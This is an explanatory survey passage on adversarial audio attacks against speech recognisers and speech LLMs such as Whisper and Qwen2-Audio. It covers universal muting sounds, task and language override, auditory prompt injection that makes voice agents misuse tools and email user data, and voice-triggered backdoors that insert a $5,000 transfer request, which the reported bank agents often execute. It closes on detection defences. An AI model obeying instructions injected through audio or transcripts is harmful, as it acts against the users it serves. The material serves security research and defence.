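Raina and colleagues looked for one sound $a$ that makes end-of-text the first token, whatever recording follows it. Write $x^{(j)}$ for recording $j$ of $J$, $y_0$ for the control tokens that the program supplies, and $a \oplus x$ for the sound followed by the recording. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_a\; \prod_{j=1}^{J} P\big(y_1 = \text{end of text} \mid a \oplus x^{(j)},\, y_0\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_n |a[n]| \le 0.02$$

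The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples, and its peak is at most 2 per cent of the largest value an audio file can hold. After every gradient step, the program cuts any larger sample back to this limit. The sound has too few adjustable values to overfit the 2,864 audiobook recordings that the researchers used to compute it. Computing it took about half an hour on one graphics card for the smallest model and 8.4 hours for the medium one.

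The team computed a separate sound for each of eight models and tested it on 2,939 other recordings. The table gives the share of recordings with an empty transcript:

| Size | English-only | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Base | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Small | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Medium | 99.5% | 97.8% |

The average transcript shrank from about 18 words to less than one. A random sound had no effect. Whisper's check for silent segments never triggered, so the empty transcripts came from the decoder.

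Larger and multilingual models needed a longer sound. The success rate fell to almost zero on every multilingual model when the sound was cut to a quarter of its length. Raina and colleagues call the sound imperceptible based on its length and spectrogram, but they did not run a listening test. They expect it to resemble static because its energy is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. Since it plays before the speech, nothing masks it, and someone in a quiet room would probably hear a short hiss.

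### Where the muting sound fails

Most of the recordings the sound failed to silence were long. With the tiny model, the recordings it silenced averaged 17.8 words, while those it didn't silence averaged 74.6, of which only 11 were transcribed. With the medium model, the recordings it didn't silence averaged 43.2 words, of which 25 were transcribed. Nearly all the errors were missing words, so the sound shortened these transcripts without garbling them.

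Raina and colleagues also measured how sensitive the first token was to small changes in the added sound and in the speech. When the attack on the tiny model succeeded, the sensitivity was 835 for the sound and 4.8 for the speech. When it failed, the figures were 101 and 192, so the speech had more influence. Length probably matters because longer speech fills more of the encoder's 1,500 time steps, which gives the decoder far more evidence that there is something to transcribe. The added sound fills 32 steps, while a sentence of 18 words fills perhaps 300 and one of 75 words nearly all the rest. Recordings of more than half a minute are also harder to attack because Whisper splits them into segments and the sound comes before only the first.

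The sounds worked well on other kinds of English speech. On recorded talks, television programmes and sentences read by volunteers, every model produced an empty transcript at least 92.4 per cent of the time. Results were much less even when the researchers switched the multilingual models to translating foreign speech into English:

| Model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
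| Tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

Raina and colleagues suggest that the attack gets weaker as the language gets further from English, but on the small model its success rate was highest for Korean. The test also changed both the language and the task, so it can't show which change weakened the attack.

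A sound made to force end-of-text on one model did not work on another in any of the six combinations reported. The researchers think this is because end-of-text has no real sound. A word like "zoo" sounds the same whichever model transcribes it, and the vectors for spoken tokens relate to each other in similar ways across models. The relations between the end-of-text vector and the others vary more. Between the English-only tiny and base models, they differed by 12.1 on the team's measure, compared with 3.5 for an average spoken token.

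However, this difference is a poor predictor of which models the same sound can silence. When the team computed one sound for three English-only models together, it silenced tiny on 98.4 per cent of recordings and base on 99.1 per cent, even though the two differ by 12.1. It never silenced the third model, small.

### Stopping a little later

Wong and Shen tested whether an attacker could use a fainter or shorter sound. For the English-only tiny and small models, a peak of 0.005 still worked nearly as well as 0.02, and about 0.4 seconds was long enough at that level. They then tried to relax the target so that the transcript could contain a few words before it stopped. This partial suppression maximises the average log-probability of end-of-text over the first $T$ positions:

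$$\max_a\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P\big(y_t = \text{end of text} \mid a \oplus x^{(j)},\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big)$$

They report that this allows a peak of about 0.00125 or a length of about 0.3 seconds if success is judged by word error rate instead of empty transcripts.

The formula doesn't really relax the target, though. It gives a better score for a high probability of end-of-text at every position, when one high probability would be enough to end the transcript. For example, if end-of-text has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at two positions, the transcript stops within two tokens 91 per cent of the time. If both probabilities are 0.4, it does so only 64 per cent of the time, yet the formula gives this second case the better score.

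The results are mixed. On the tiny model, the new objective produced empty transcripts for 97.9 per cent of recordings, compared with 80.4 per cent for the original, though the original reached 93.3 per cent in another test. On the small model, the new objective reached only 22.5 per cent, compared with 94.8 per cent for the original, but Wong and Shen say the new objective's optimisation had not converged. They ran most tests only once. Training on several positions might still help against programs that block the end-of-text token at the first position, because the decoder could stop at the second, but they did not try this.

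### The wrong language

When the user doesn't set a language, multilingual Whisper predicts one of its 99 language tokens before transcribing. Olivier and Raj altered 100 recordings in each of seven languages so that Whisper medium would detect English, Tagalog or Serbian. This took 30 optimisation steps at an SNR of 45 decibels. Their attack to force a chosen sentence used up to 2,000 steps, and its average SNR on the same model was 29.5 decibels, or about 35 times as much noise energy.

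The attack degraded the transcripts without targeting particular words. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of Whisper's training data, the word error rate rose above 100 per cent, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mix of the true language and the false one. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, the rate could reach 75 per cent or more. English and Italian, which have far more training data, were less affected, but their error rates still rose by 16 to 60 percentage points when the false language differed from the true one.

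Olivier and Raj also computed a single 30-second perturbation from 70 sentences, ten per language, to make Whisper detect Serbian in any recording. At an SNR of almost 40 decibels, it added 20 to 40 points to the word error rate in each of the seven languages. Setting the language in advance would block both versions.

### Overriding the task

Whisper's task token sets whether it transcribes or translates, and no sound can change that token. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) tried to make the token ineffective. They had Whisper medium translate French recordings into English, then set it to transcribe and looked for a sound that, when played before the speech, maximised the probability of those translations.

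| Setting | Peak limit of sound | Length | Probability that output is English | WER against English reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | No sound | – | 0% | 115% |
| Transcribe | 0.02 | 0.64 s | 42.9% | 91.5% |
| Transcribe | 0.2 | 0.64 s | 62.4% | 79.4% |
| Transcribe | 2.0 | 5.12 s | 98.2% | 57.6% |
| Translate | No sound | – | 100% | 55.3% |

The probabilities come from a language detector, averaged over all recordings. Nearly every output was either entirely English or not English at all, so 42.9 per cent is also roughly the share of recordings on which the attack worked. The last sound was eight times as long as the others and had no real limit on loudness, because samples in an audio file normally run from −1 to 1.

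Making Whisper output English was easier than making it translate well. With sounds of this strength made for German and Russian speech, about 95 per cent of the output was English, but the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. For Russian, the word error rate was 96.8 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent when the user asks for a translation.

Speech LLMs take their task from a written instruction, which allows many more tasks. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, first tried to silence two of them, Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech:

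| Length of sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

Granite-Speech and Qwen2-Audio both needed longer sounds than Whisper did. The sound worked less well on Granite-Speech with beam search, which Ma and colleagues attribute to a default setting that favours longer outputs. The sound for Qwen2-Audio also worked with instructions that the team had not used to compute it. When the model was asked to translate into French, the sound silenced at least 97 per cent of recordings in four English collections.

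The researchers then told Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French and played a sound meant to make it transcribe the English instead. A language detector classified 80.8 per cent of the output as French without the sound and 0.2 per cent with it. The English transcripts had a word error rate of 6.3 per cent, close to the 5.2 per cent when a user asks for a transcript. The sound worked equally well against an instruction to translate into Chinese.

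The override was sometimes partial. When asked to identify the speaker's gender and reply in French, the model still got the gender right in 91.5 per cent of cases, but it replied in English. A second sound, computed from human transcripts instead of the model's own, lowered the accuracy to 55.6 per cent because the model often transcribed the speech instead of answering.

Ma and colleagues also made sounds that silence some groups of speakers more than others. One silenced 92.2 per cent of women's recordings and 14.7 per cent of men's. Another, aimed at men, silenced 71.2 per cent of their recordings but did not silence most of the women's. Other sounds targeted speakers of a particular language. One silenced 92.6 per cent of Chinese recordings and no English ones, though it raised the error rate for English from 5.6 to 14.9 per cent.

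### Towards a target or away from the original

Making all these sounds required the parameters of the whole model. Ziv and colleagues used only the encoder's parameters to make Qwen2-Audio transcribe ordinary speech as "Unlock the door" and two other phrases. Their attack used half as much memory as an attack on the whole model and ran 3.7 times as fast. They compared only memory and speed, so it remains unclear whether attacking the encoder alone is as effective.

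"Hey Qwen" was the hardest of the three phrases to force. Ziv and colleagues attribute this to a collection of one-word recordings that last only a second, on which its success rate was 61.0 per cent. But it also reached only 78.1 and 79.4 per cent on two collections of longer recordings, where "Unlock the door" reached 97.7 and 94.5. The decoder may also contribute. "Unlock the" makes "door" likely, whereas few sentences in any training data contain "Hey Qwen", so producing it depends more on the encoder's output.

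Zhang and colleagues also attack encoders but have no target phrase. Their program pushes the representations of the altered speech away from those of the original by minimising

$$\ell_{\mathrm{sem}} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \cos\big(f_k(x),\, f_k(x+\delta)\big)$$

where the four $f_k$ are a speech tokenizer called S3Tokenizer, HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and plain MFCCs. A masking model like that of Qin and colleagues limits how audible the change is. The program runs for 500 steps and needs about 22 seconds of computing for each second of audio.

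On a collection of English speech from one speaker, the average SNR was 16.3 decibels. The random noise used for comparison was slightly louder, at 15.2. These are the word error rates:

| Recogniser | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT (used to prepare the audio) | 2.7% | 3.2% | 156.9% |
| Whisper (used to prepare the audio) | 2.1% | 2.2% | 111.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% |
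| iFlytek | 3.6% | 3.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.9% | 2.5% | 43.7% |
| FireRed-ASR | 2.0% | 2.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% |
| Doubao | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% |

The attack was far weaker on recognisers that the program had not used, but it still caused all of them to make many more errors than random noise did. Speech LLMs made even more errors. Qwen2-Audio's error rate on the same collection rose from 3 to 97.3 per cent, though it shares its encoder design with one of the four representations. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose parameters are secret, had an error rate of 81.3 per cent on Chinese speech. The attack also lowered four speech LLMs' average score on questions about audio, graded by another language model, from 7.58 to 5.48.

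### Why a sentence is harder

With greedy decoding, forcing a chosen phrase of $M$ tokens requires meeting $M+1$ conditions: each token, and the end-of-text token after the last one, must have the highest score at its position. An empty transcript requires only one, because $M$ is zero. Forcing a wrong language also requires one, but the choice is among 99 candidate languages instead of the whole vocabulary. An attacker who only wants errors needs even less, because breaking any one of the correct transcript's conditions is enough.

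The end-of-text token is also a good target because every training transcript ends with it, so the decoder has learned to output it after all kinds of speech. Decoding stops once it appears, so no later token can correct the transcript.

Results for multilingual Whisper medium show how much the target matters:

| Aim | Sound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any errors | Made for each recording, SNR 40 dB | WER rises from 1.5% to 38.9% |
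| Empty transcript | One for all, 0.64 s, peak 0.02 | 97.8% of recordings |
| English instead of French | One for all, 0.64 s, peak 0.02 | About 43% of recordings |
| Chosen sentence | Made for each recording, average SNR 29.5 dB | 11 of 17 recordings |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because both sounds had the same limits, though they were tested on different recordings. The last row exaggerates how hard it is to force sentences, because the perturbation had to override speech playing at the same time. A sound played before the speech doesn't have to do this.

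Forcing a sentence is also easier than its number of tokens suggests. If a sentence required 11 conditions, and each held independently for 99 per cent of recordings, all 11 would hold for about 90 per cent. In practice each correct token makes the next more likely, and most of the difficulty is in forcing the first. Outputs that depend on what the person says seem harder to force than a fixed sentence. To turn a French transcript into an English translation, the sound has to change every word of the output while leaving the speech intelligible to the model.

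The easiest output to force also depends on whether the attacker has access to the model's parameters. An attacker who does can force an empty transcript with less added sound than any other output requires. The sounds that produce empty transcripts don't work without that access, so the realistic aim is to cause transcription errors of any kind.

### When an agent acts on the transcript

Even an empty transcript can do harm. Some platforms transcribe uploads to find hate speech, and Raina and colleagues warn that they could miss it in a recording altered to produce no transcript. The same alteration could also protect a private call from someone who tries to transcribe it without permission. Forcing a chosen sentence becomes much more dangerous when the transcript goes to an AI agent that can send email or move money.

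*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a recording. For example, a user might ask an audio-language model to summarise an online video without knowing that the attacker has altered its sound. The altered audio makes the model write the attacker's instruction into its own response, and the model then acts on that instruction as if the user had given it.

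The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the team optimised each recording for many requests and steered the model's attention towards the altered audio. They shaped the change to resemble the echo of a room. On 13 models, the attack caused six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing requests to misusing tools, with average success rates of 79 to 96 per cent on requests not used in the optimisation.

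The team also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure run sensitive searches, download malicious files and email a user's information to others. They assumed access to the parameters of the target model or a closely related one, and many companies publish these parameters. They reported the problem to both companies.

All these attacks alter the audio and leave the model intact. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) instead tampered with speech models during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, so that ordinary speech from one person produced false text. The person's voice is the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the recording. A model altered in this way has a backdoor.

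The team first trained the model to tell 251 speakers apart while it continued to learn transcription. They then trained it on the target's voice with false transcripts and on other voices with correct ones. Two minutes of the target's real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program were enough. With the actress Judi Dench as the target, Whisper medium transcribed 90.2 per cent of her new recordings as "I am hacked", but only 1.7 per cent of other people's. When the targets were four other actors, the success rate was between 49.9 and 67.7 per cent.

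Even when the researchers controlled the training, a fixed output was easier to force than one that depends on the speech. When they trained the model to reverse the meaning of what Dench said by adding or removing a "not", it succeeded in only 35.0 per cent of cases.

They also trained Whisper medium to add a request for a $5,000 transfer to her transcripts, which it did for 93.2 per cent of her recordings. The transcripts went to AI agents in a simulated bank. When the request appeared, Claude Haiku made the transfer in 47.9 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 57.3, Claude Sonnet in 70.8 and Claude Opus in 82.3. The figure for GPT-4o varied greatly between training runs. Zorz (2026) points out in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* that the request didn't have to look strange, because it seemed to come straight from the user. An agent that receives only text cannot check it against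 the recording.

Cleaning the audio does little against this kind of backdoor unless it disguises the speaker's voice, because the fault is in the model and nobody has added anything to the sound. Further training on ordinary speech can help. According to Zorz, it almost completely removed the backdoor from Whisper, though a Qwen model kept a good part of it.

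## Is the feature stage the weak point?

A backdoor is plainly a fault of the trained network. With altered audio, the blame is harder to place, because the sound passes through the front end before the network receives anything. No training can help where two sounds have identical features, but if the features differ at all, a better network could in principle give the right answer. Write $F$ for the front end and $N$ for the network. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change in the network's scores is roughly

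$$\Delta z \approx J_N\,J_F\,\delta$$

where $J_F$ holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the audio samples, and $J_N$ the derivatives of the scores with respect to the features. A quiet perturbation can have a large effect because either matrix is large in the relevant direction, or both are.

### Why researchers blame the front end

Abdullah and colleagues argue in their 2020 survey that hand-coded features expose speech recognisers to a class of attacks that image classifiers don't face. These attacks exploit differences between what the features keep and what people hear, so they depend little on the model. One of them worked on all 12 systems its inventors tried. These attacks also need only a few queries per sound, while methods that estimate a gradient from a recogniser's answers need hundreds of thousands.

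The 2021 survey by Chen and colleagues also attributes the weakness to information lost during feature extraction. It adds that some front ends boost high frequencies, which amplifies anything the attacker has put there.

Chen and colleagues suggest a further attack on the steps before the network, modelled on images that show one thing at full size and another when shrunk. The audio version would exploit the change in sampling rate. If software goes from 48,000 to 16,000 samples per second by keeping every third sample, an almost inaudible tone at 15,000 Hz becomes one at 1,000 Hz. Nobody had reported such an attack on speech when they wrote. Proper resampling software prevents it by filtering out the high frequencies first.

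Repairing the front end is hard. Abdullah and colleagues point out that techniques such as the Fourier transform took decades to develop and account for much of recognisers' accuracy. They also doubt that training the network on attacked examples could make up for a weak front end, partly because it might make ordinary transcripts worse.

The case for calling the front end the weak point rests on five properties: it is fixed, shared between products, public, lossy and differentiable. But almost any neural network is differentiable too, since developers train networks by gradient descent, and some recognisers are just as public, since anyone can download the parameters of Whisper or Qwen3-ASR. Only the other three properties set the front end apart: many products use the same one, training doesn't change it, and it discards part of the sound.

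### How much the logarithm contributes

The logarithm is the front-end step most likely to make $J_F$ large. Adding 0.01 units of energy to a mel band that holds 0.01 units changes its logarithm about 70 times as much as adding the same energy to a band that holds 1 unit.

This comparison assumes that energies add, which is reasonable for random noise. An attacker who uses the gradient can do better by adding waves in step with those already there, so that the amplitudes add instead. Because energy is the square of amplitude, raising the amplitude in the loud band from 1 to 1.1 raises the energy from 1 to 1.21.

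| Energy already in the band | Rise in the natural logarithm if energies add | Rise if the waves are in step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

For a computed perturbation, the attacker's advantage in the quiet band shrinks from 70-fold to about sevenfold. The logarithm still makes the gaps in speech easier to attack, but loud bands are much more vulnerable than the usual calculation suggests.

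Whisper's floor, 80 decibels below the loudest cell, limits the effect in the quietest cells. If a cell has a ten-billionth of the loudest cell's energy, increasing its energy elevenfold would raise its natural logarithm by 2.4, but both values lie below the floor, so the feature doesn't change. Recordings with ordinary room noise probably have few cells that quiet, so the floor removes the most extreme cases and leaves most of the sensitivity in place.

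Normalisation has less effect. Whisper divides all its logarithms by the same constant, which shrinks changes in quiet and loud bands by the same factor. Some other systems divide each band by its own standard deviation, which can magnify a change in a band whose level hardly varies.

Whether these changes affect the output depends on the network. Ordinary background noise also fills the quiet bands first, so a network trained on noisy speech probably learns to give them little weight. Isolating the logarithm's effect would require attacking the same network with several kinds of compression. The tools exist, but no one seems to have published that comparison. *LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) describes a front end that learns its filtering, pooling, compression and normalisation, and that outperformed mel filter banks at classifying speech, music and animal sounds. *Should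 Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) describes filters that also adjust while the system is running, because fixed mel filters cope badly with large changes in loudness. The evidence in both papers is about ordinary sounds, so it remains unclear how well these front ends would handle sounds computed to fool a recogniser.

### Recognisers without a fixed front end

Carlini and Wagner's attack works as reliably on wav2vec 2.0, which learns its own filters from raw samples, as on transformers with mel features, but it needs about three times as much noise energy. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* reports an average signal-to-noise ratio of 32 to 35 decibels for wav2vec 2.0 and 37 to 40 for the transformers.

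The fixed front end may account for that gap, but recognisers with the same kind of features differ far more among themselves. The two recurrent models resisted the attack much better than the transformers did. These two models share an encoder, but one applies CTC directly to the encoder's output and the other adds a decoder. The attack succeeded less often on the version with a decoder and needed louder noise there. The front end can't explain this difference, because both models have the same one. The researchers suspect that greater depth makes the gradients less useful to an attacker.

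Prescott and colleagues' results give more support to the theory that the front end is at fault, since computed noise of the same maximum amplitude caused far more errors in Whisper base than in wav2vec 2.0. But Whisper also has a decoder in which one wrong token affects all the later ones, and the two models were trained very differently, so the comparison can't show whether the input caused the difference in errors.

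A lossy front end can also remove part of an attack. If someone computes a perturbation on a raw-waveform model and plays it to the original Whisper, the front end throws away whatever lies in the directions that leave the grid unchanged, which are about half of them. This is no help against an attacker who has Whisper itself. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the features, the gradient at the samples is

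$$\nabla_x \ell = J_F^{\top} g$$

and this has no component in any direction that the front end ignores.

### Taking a small recogniser apart

Abdullah and colleagues found that audio computed for a targeted attack on one recogniser almost never works on another with the same front end, even when the two are copies trained with the same data, settings and random seed. This suggests that the shared front end is not the main cause of targeted attacks, because if it were, the audio should work on both. Graphics cards introduce small random differences during training, and these seem to be enough for the copies to learn different boundaries between outputs. The copies have the same $J_F$, so the failure to transfer must come from $J_N$.

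Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), then looked for the parts that prevent transfer. They built a recogniser with only about 250,000 parameters, which computed MFCCs and recognised single spoken digits from one to nine. They trained five identical copies, altered recordings until one copy output a chosen wrong digit with more than 99 per cent confidence, and counted how often the other four output the same digit. Then they changed one thing at a time and trained new copies:

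| Change | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trained layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolution instead of the recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label per clip instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| Pictures of digits instead of sound | 19% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits per clip instead of one | 4% |

Attacks transferred more easily when the fixed features (MFCCs) were removed, the opposite of what we would expect if those features were the common weakness. The researchers think MFCCs smooth the network's input and so help it learn smoother boundaries. In support of this, as the attack ran from 50 to 500 steps and fitted itself to one copy of the network, transfer fell from 65 to 57 per cent without MFCCs but stayed level with them. However, MFCCs made less difference than anything else in the table.

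The length of the target matters much more. If each digit transferred independently in 42 per cent of cases, all four would transfer in 3 per cent, close to the 4 per cent measured. By the same reasoning, a ten-word sentence would almost never transfer. But these figures come from a small recogniser and can't simply be scaled up. On full-size recognisers, the transfer rate was zero whatever the team removed.

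A transfer test also can't completely rule out the front end as a weak point. The logarithm could make every network easier to attack, but if each network needed a different perturbation, the audio would still fail to transfer. The test does rule out a single flaw in the features that one quiet perturbation could exploit in every network. Consistent with this, the muting sounds for Whisper failed to transfer between models of different sizes, although those models all compute their features in the same way.

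### What two recognisers have to share

Untargeted attacks transfer more easily, so they show better which shared parts matter. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* gives word error rates for perturbations prepared on one recogniser and tested on another at an SNR of 25 decibels:

| Prepared on | Tested on | Main things in common | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
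| Recurrent, CTC | Recurrent, with decoder | Front end and encoder | 5.0% | 121% |
| Transformer, CTC | Recurrent, with decoder | Front end | 5.0% | 14.1% |
| Recurrent, CTC | Transformer, with decoder | Front end | 4.1% | 34.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | Pretrained weights | 6.3% | 80.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | Method of pretraining | 2.9% | 45.9% |

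The models in the table also learned from the same collection of audiobooks. Sharing a front end allowed some damage, but sharing learned weights allowed much more, with or without a mel filter bank. Even a shared front end and encoder were not enough to make a second model output a chosen sentence. When the researchers moved targeted audio between the two recurrent models, 86 per cent of the words in the transcript still differed from the target.

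The wav2vec 2.0 models did better as carriers of chosen sentences, and Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, studied why. These models start with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from recordings without transcripts, typically by predicting parts of the audio that the program has hidden from it. The team altered 85 recordings using two such models at once, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, with a third to decide when to stop. The average SNR was 30 decibels. They then tried the results on 12 other models:

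| Models tested | Words of the chosen sentence |
|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of recordings | 50 to 81% |
| Two pretrained on other or additional recordings | 20 and 22% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6 to 8% |

The percentages are 100 minus the word error rate against the target, so 81 per cent does not mean that 81 per cent of the sentences matched the target exactly. This is still far more transfer than earlier studies had found, and it occurred between models that take raw audio and have no fixed features to share.

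The last row of the table can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of input features, because the SpeechBrain models among those four lack pretraining and also take mel features. In a second experiment, Olivier and colleagues isolated pretraining by training wav2vec 2.0 networks from scratch on the same raw input. Altered audio made with well-trained pretrained models led other pretrained models to output between 25 and 47 per cent of the target's characters correctly, but the figure was at most 11 per cent for models trained from scratch. Two unrelated sentences can score up to about 20 per cent on this measure by chance, so the attack failed completely on the models trained from scratch.

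The lower accuracy of the networks trained from scratch does not seem to explain the result, because pretrained models that had learned to transcribe from only one or ten hours of speech were no more accurate and were still vulnerable.

Olivier and colleagues suggest that transcription requires only some of the cues in speech, so two networks trained only to transcribe may rely on different ones. Predicting missing audio requires nearly all the cues, so networks trained to do that should differ less in which ones they use. The researchers did not directly test whether the networks use the same cues, but they did show that less demanding targets transfer better. When they tried only to add the word "But" to the start of a transcript, the perturbation transferred between separately trained recognisers in 18 per cent of cases on average.

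Shared weights are an even more direct link. *TransferBreaker* studies companies that take a public model, train it further on their own data and keep the result secret. The researchers further trained two versions of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and Meta's multilingual MMS model for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations computed on the public originals, at an SNR of at least 27 decibels, raised the average word error rate of the private versions from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent. The weakness persisted after 1,000 hours of further training. Whisper has a mel front end and the other two take raw audio, so inherited weights explain the weakness better than a shared front end does. Training against these perturbations cut the error rate to 27.8 per cent without replacing any model's front end.

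The same thing may have happened with CommanderSong. Its altered songs worked on iFLYTEK's recogniser but not on DeepSpeech, and Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFLYTEK had adapted the Kaldi model the attackers had used to prepare the songs.

### When sounds carry over without shared weights

Chen and colleagues dispute that targeted transfer is nearly impossible. They think the earlier perturbations contained too little of the target phrase, so they computed sturdier ones on an early release of DeepSpeech, adding simulated noise during the optimisation. They then tried the successful sounds on a later release and on Microsoft's commercial service:

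| Phrase | Worked on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Worked on Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is my car" | 140 of 141 | 120 of 141 |
| "How is the weather" | 13 of 78 | 75 of 78 |
| "Open the front door" | 10 of 59 | 13 of 59 |
| "Open the website" | 0 of 69 | 30 of 69 |
| "Turn off the light" | 0 of 92 | 87 of 92 |

An attacker can therefore make a recogniser output chosen phrases without knowing anything about it. But the pattern doesn't fit a flaw in common features well, because such a flaw should make a sound work more reliably on the next release of the same program than on another company's product. The perturbations were also loud, with signal-to-noise ratios of roughly 4 to 12 decibels, so the noise had between 6 and 40 per cent of the recording's energy. Noise that loud may simply contain enough of the phrase for several recognisers to pick it up, as they would a faint second voice.

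In untargeted attacks, a single sound can work on many recordings and more than one model. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) built a nine-second perturbation for DeepSpeech by going through 5,000 recordings in turn. Whenever DeepSpeech still transcribed a recording mostly correctly, their program added the smallest extra change it could find that spoiled the transcript, then cut the total perturbation back to a fixed maximum. They counted an attack as successful if the changes to the transcript, measured in characters, exceeded half its length. With its peak 32 decibels below that of the speech, the perturbation succeeded on 89 per cent of new recordings.

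The same sound succeeded on 42 per cent of recordings with a recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional network. A version 2.5 decibels louder succeeded on 63 per cent but made no real difference on DeepSpeech. Neekhara and colleagues took this as evidence that the attack generalises across architectures. It does to some extent, but two recognisers are too few to tell whether the cause is their front ends, their networks or their training data. The steep rise also suggests that loudness itself contributed to the errors on WaveNet.

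A more recent experiment gives a better idea of what transfers between recognisers. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, attacked DeepSpeech2 in the usual way, but also made the altered recording more like a recording of a different sentence, as represented in one layer of the pretrained network WavLM. Added to Carlini and Wagner's attack, this raised the share of badly damaged transcripts from 29.5 to 60 per cent on Whisper large-v3, from 12.5 to 38.5 on Alibaba's service and from 26 to 62 on iFLYTEK's. The SNR stayed at 8.8 decibels, so a louder alteration doesn't explain the gain, although the audio was already poor, with an automatic quality score of 1.7 out of 5.

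Layers near WavLM's input helped more than deeper ones. Jin and colleagues had expected the deeper layers, which are closer to the meaning of speech, to work better. They now think early layers hold basic acoustic patterns that most recognisers use in some form. This comes closest to a weakness at the feature stage, but WavLM takes raw audio and Whisper takes a mel spectrogram. The patterns they share come from speech itself, and any front end good enough for transcription has to preserve them. Liao and colleagues' vocoder audio, which also disrupted both kinds of recogniser, may work for the same reason.

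### Where the blame falls

| Attack | Part played by the front end | Part played by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Loud tones above the recogniser's range | Removes them, so only people hear them | None |
| Reversed stretches, or noise in place of pitch | Removes much of the difference from normal speech | Has to tolerate the rest |
| Deleting faint components | The logarithm enlarges the change | Relies on sounds that people don't need |
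| A chosen sentence in a quiet perturbation | Passes the change on, perhaps enlarged in quiet bands | Turns it into the sentence |
| A short sound that empties the transcript | Passes the sound on | Outputs end-of-text |
| Wrong words on an unknown recogniser | Unclear, probably small | Similar or inherited weights |

Hidden commands depend heavily on the front end, while attacks computed with gradients depend mainly on the network. Attacks that delete faint components fall in between, and nobody has measured how much of their effect comes from the logarithm.

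Replacing the mel filter bank with trained layers would therefore be a poor general remedy. Attackers would no longer know for certain which details the recogniser ignores, but the digit experiment suggests that computed perturbations could also transfer more easily. The recogniser would also still ignore some sounds that people can hear. Wav2vec 2.0 has no mel filters, but like Whisper it takes in 16,000 samples per second, so a loud tone above 8,000 Hz can still drown out a spoken command for people in the room without reaching the network.

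## What do defences achieve?

Replacing the mel filter bank would not stop most attacks, so researchers usually keep the features and add protection around them. ACE, which fills in deleted frequencies, and the 2016 detector for hidden commands each dealt with one narrow kind of attack. Other defences target perturbations that an attacker computes with gradients.

How well defences work depends largely on what the attacker knows. An attacker unaware of the defence prepares audio for the undefended recogniser. Optimised perturbations only just work, so almost any disturbance spoils them. An adaptive attacker knows of the defence and includes it in the optimisation. Many defences that look excellent against unaware attackers fail against adaptive ones.

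### Comparing two transcripts

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built a detector on this fragility. It transcribes each recording twice, once as it arrives and once after a transformation $g$, and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much:

$$d\big(C(x),\, C(g(x))\big) > t$$

Here $C$ gives the transcript, $d$ is the share of characters that differ, and $t$ is a threshold. The best transformation computes a mel spectrogram and rebuilds the sound from it. The rebuilt sound has slightly different features, even though the recogniser discards much the same detail itself, because the program has to estimate the energies inside each band and then all the phases. The recogniser can still transcribe ordinary speech after this change, but a finely tuned perturbation usually stops working.

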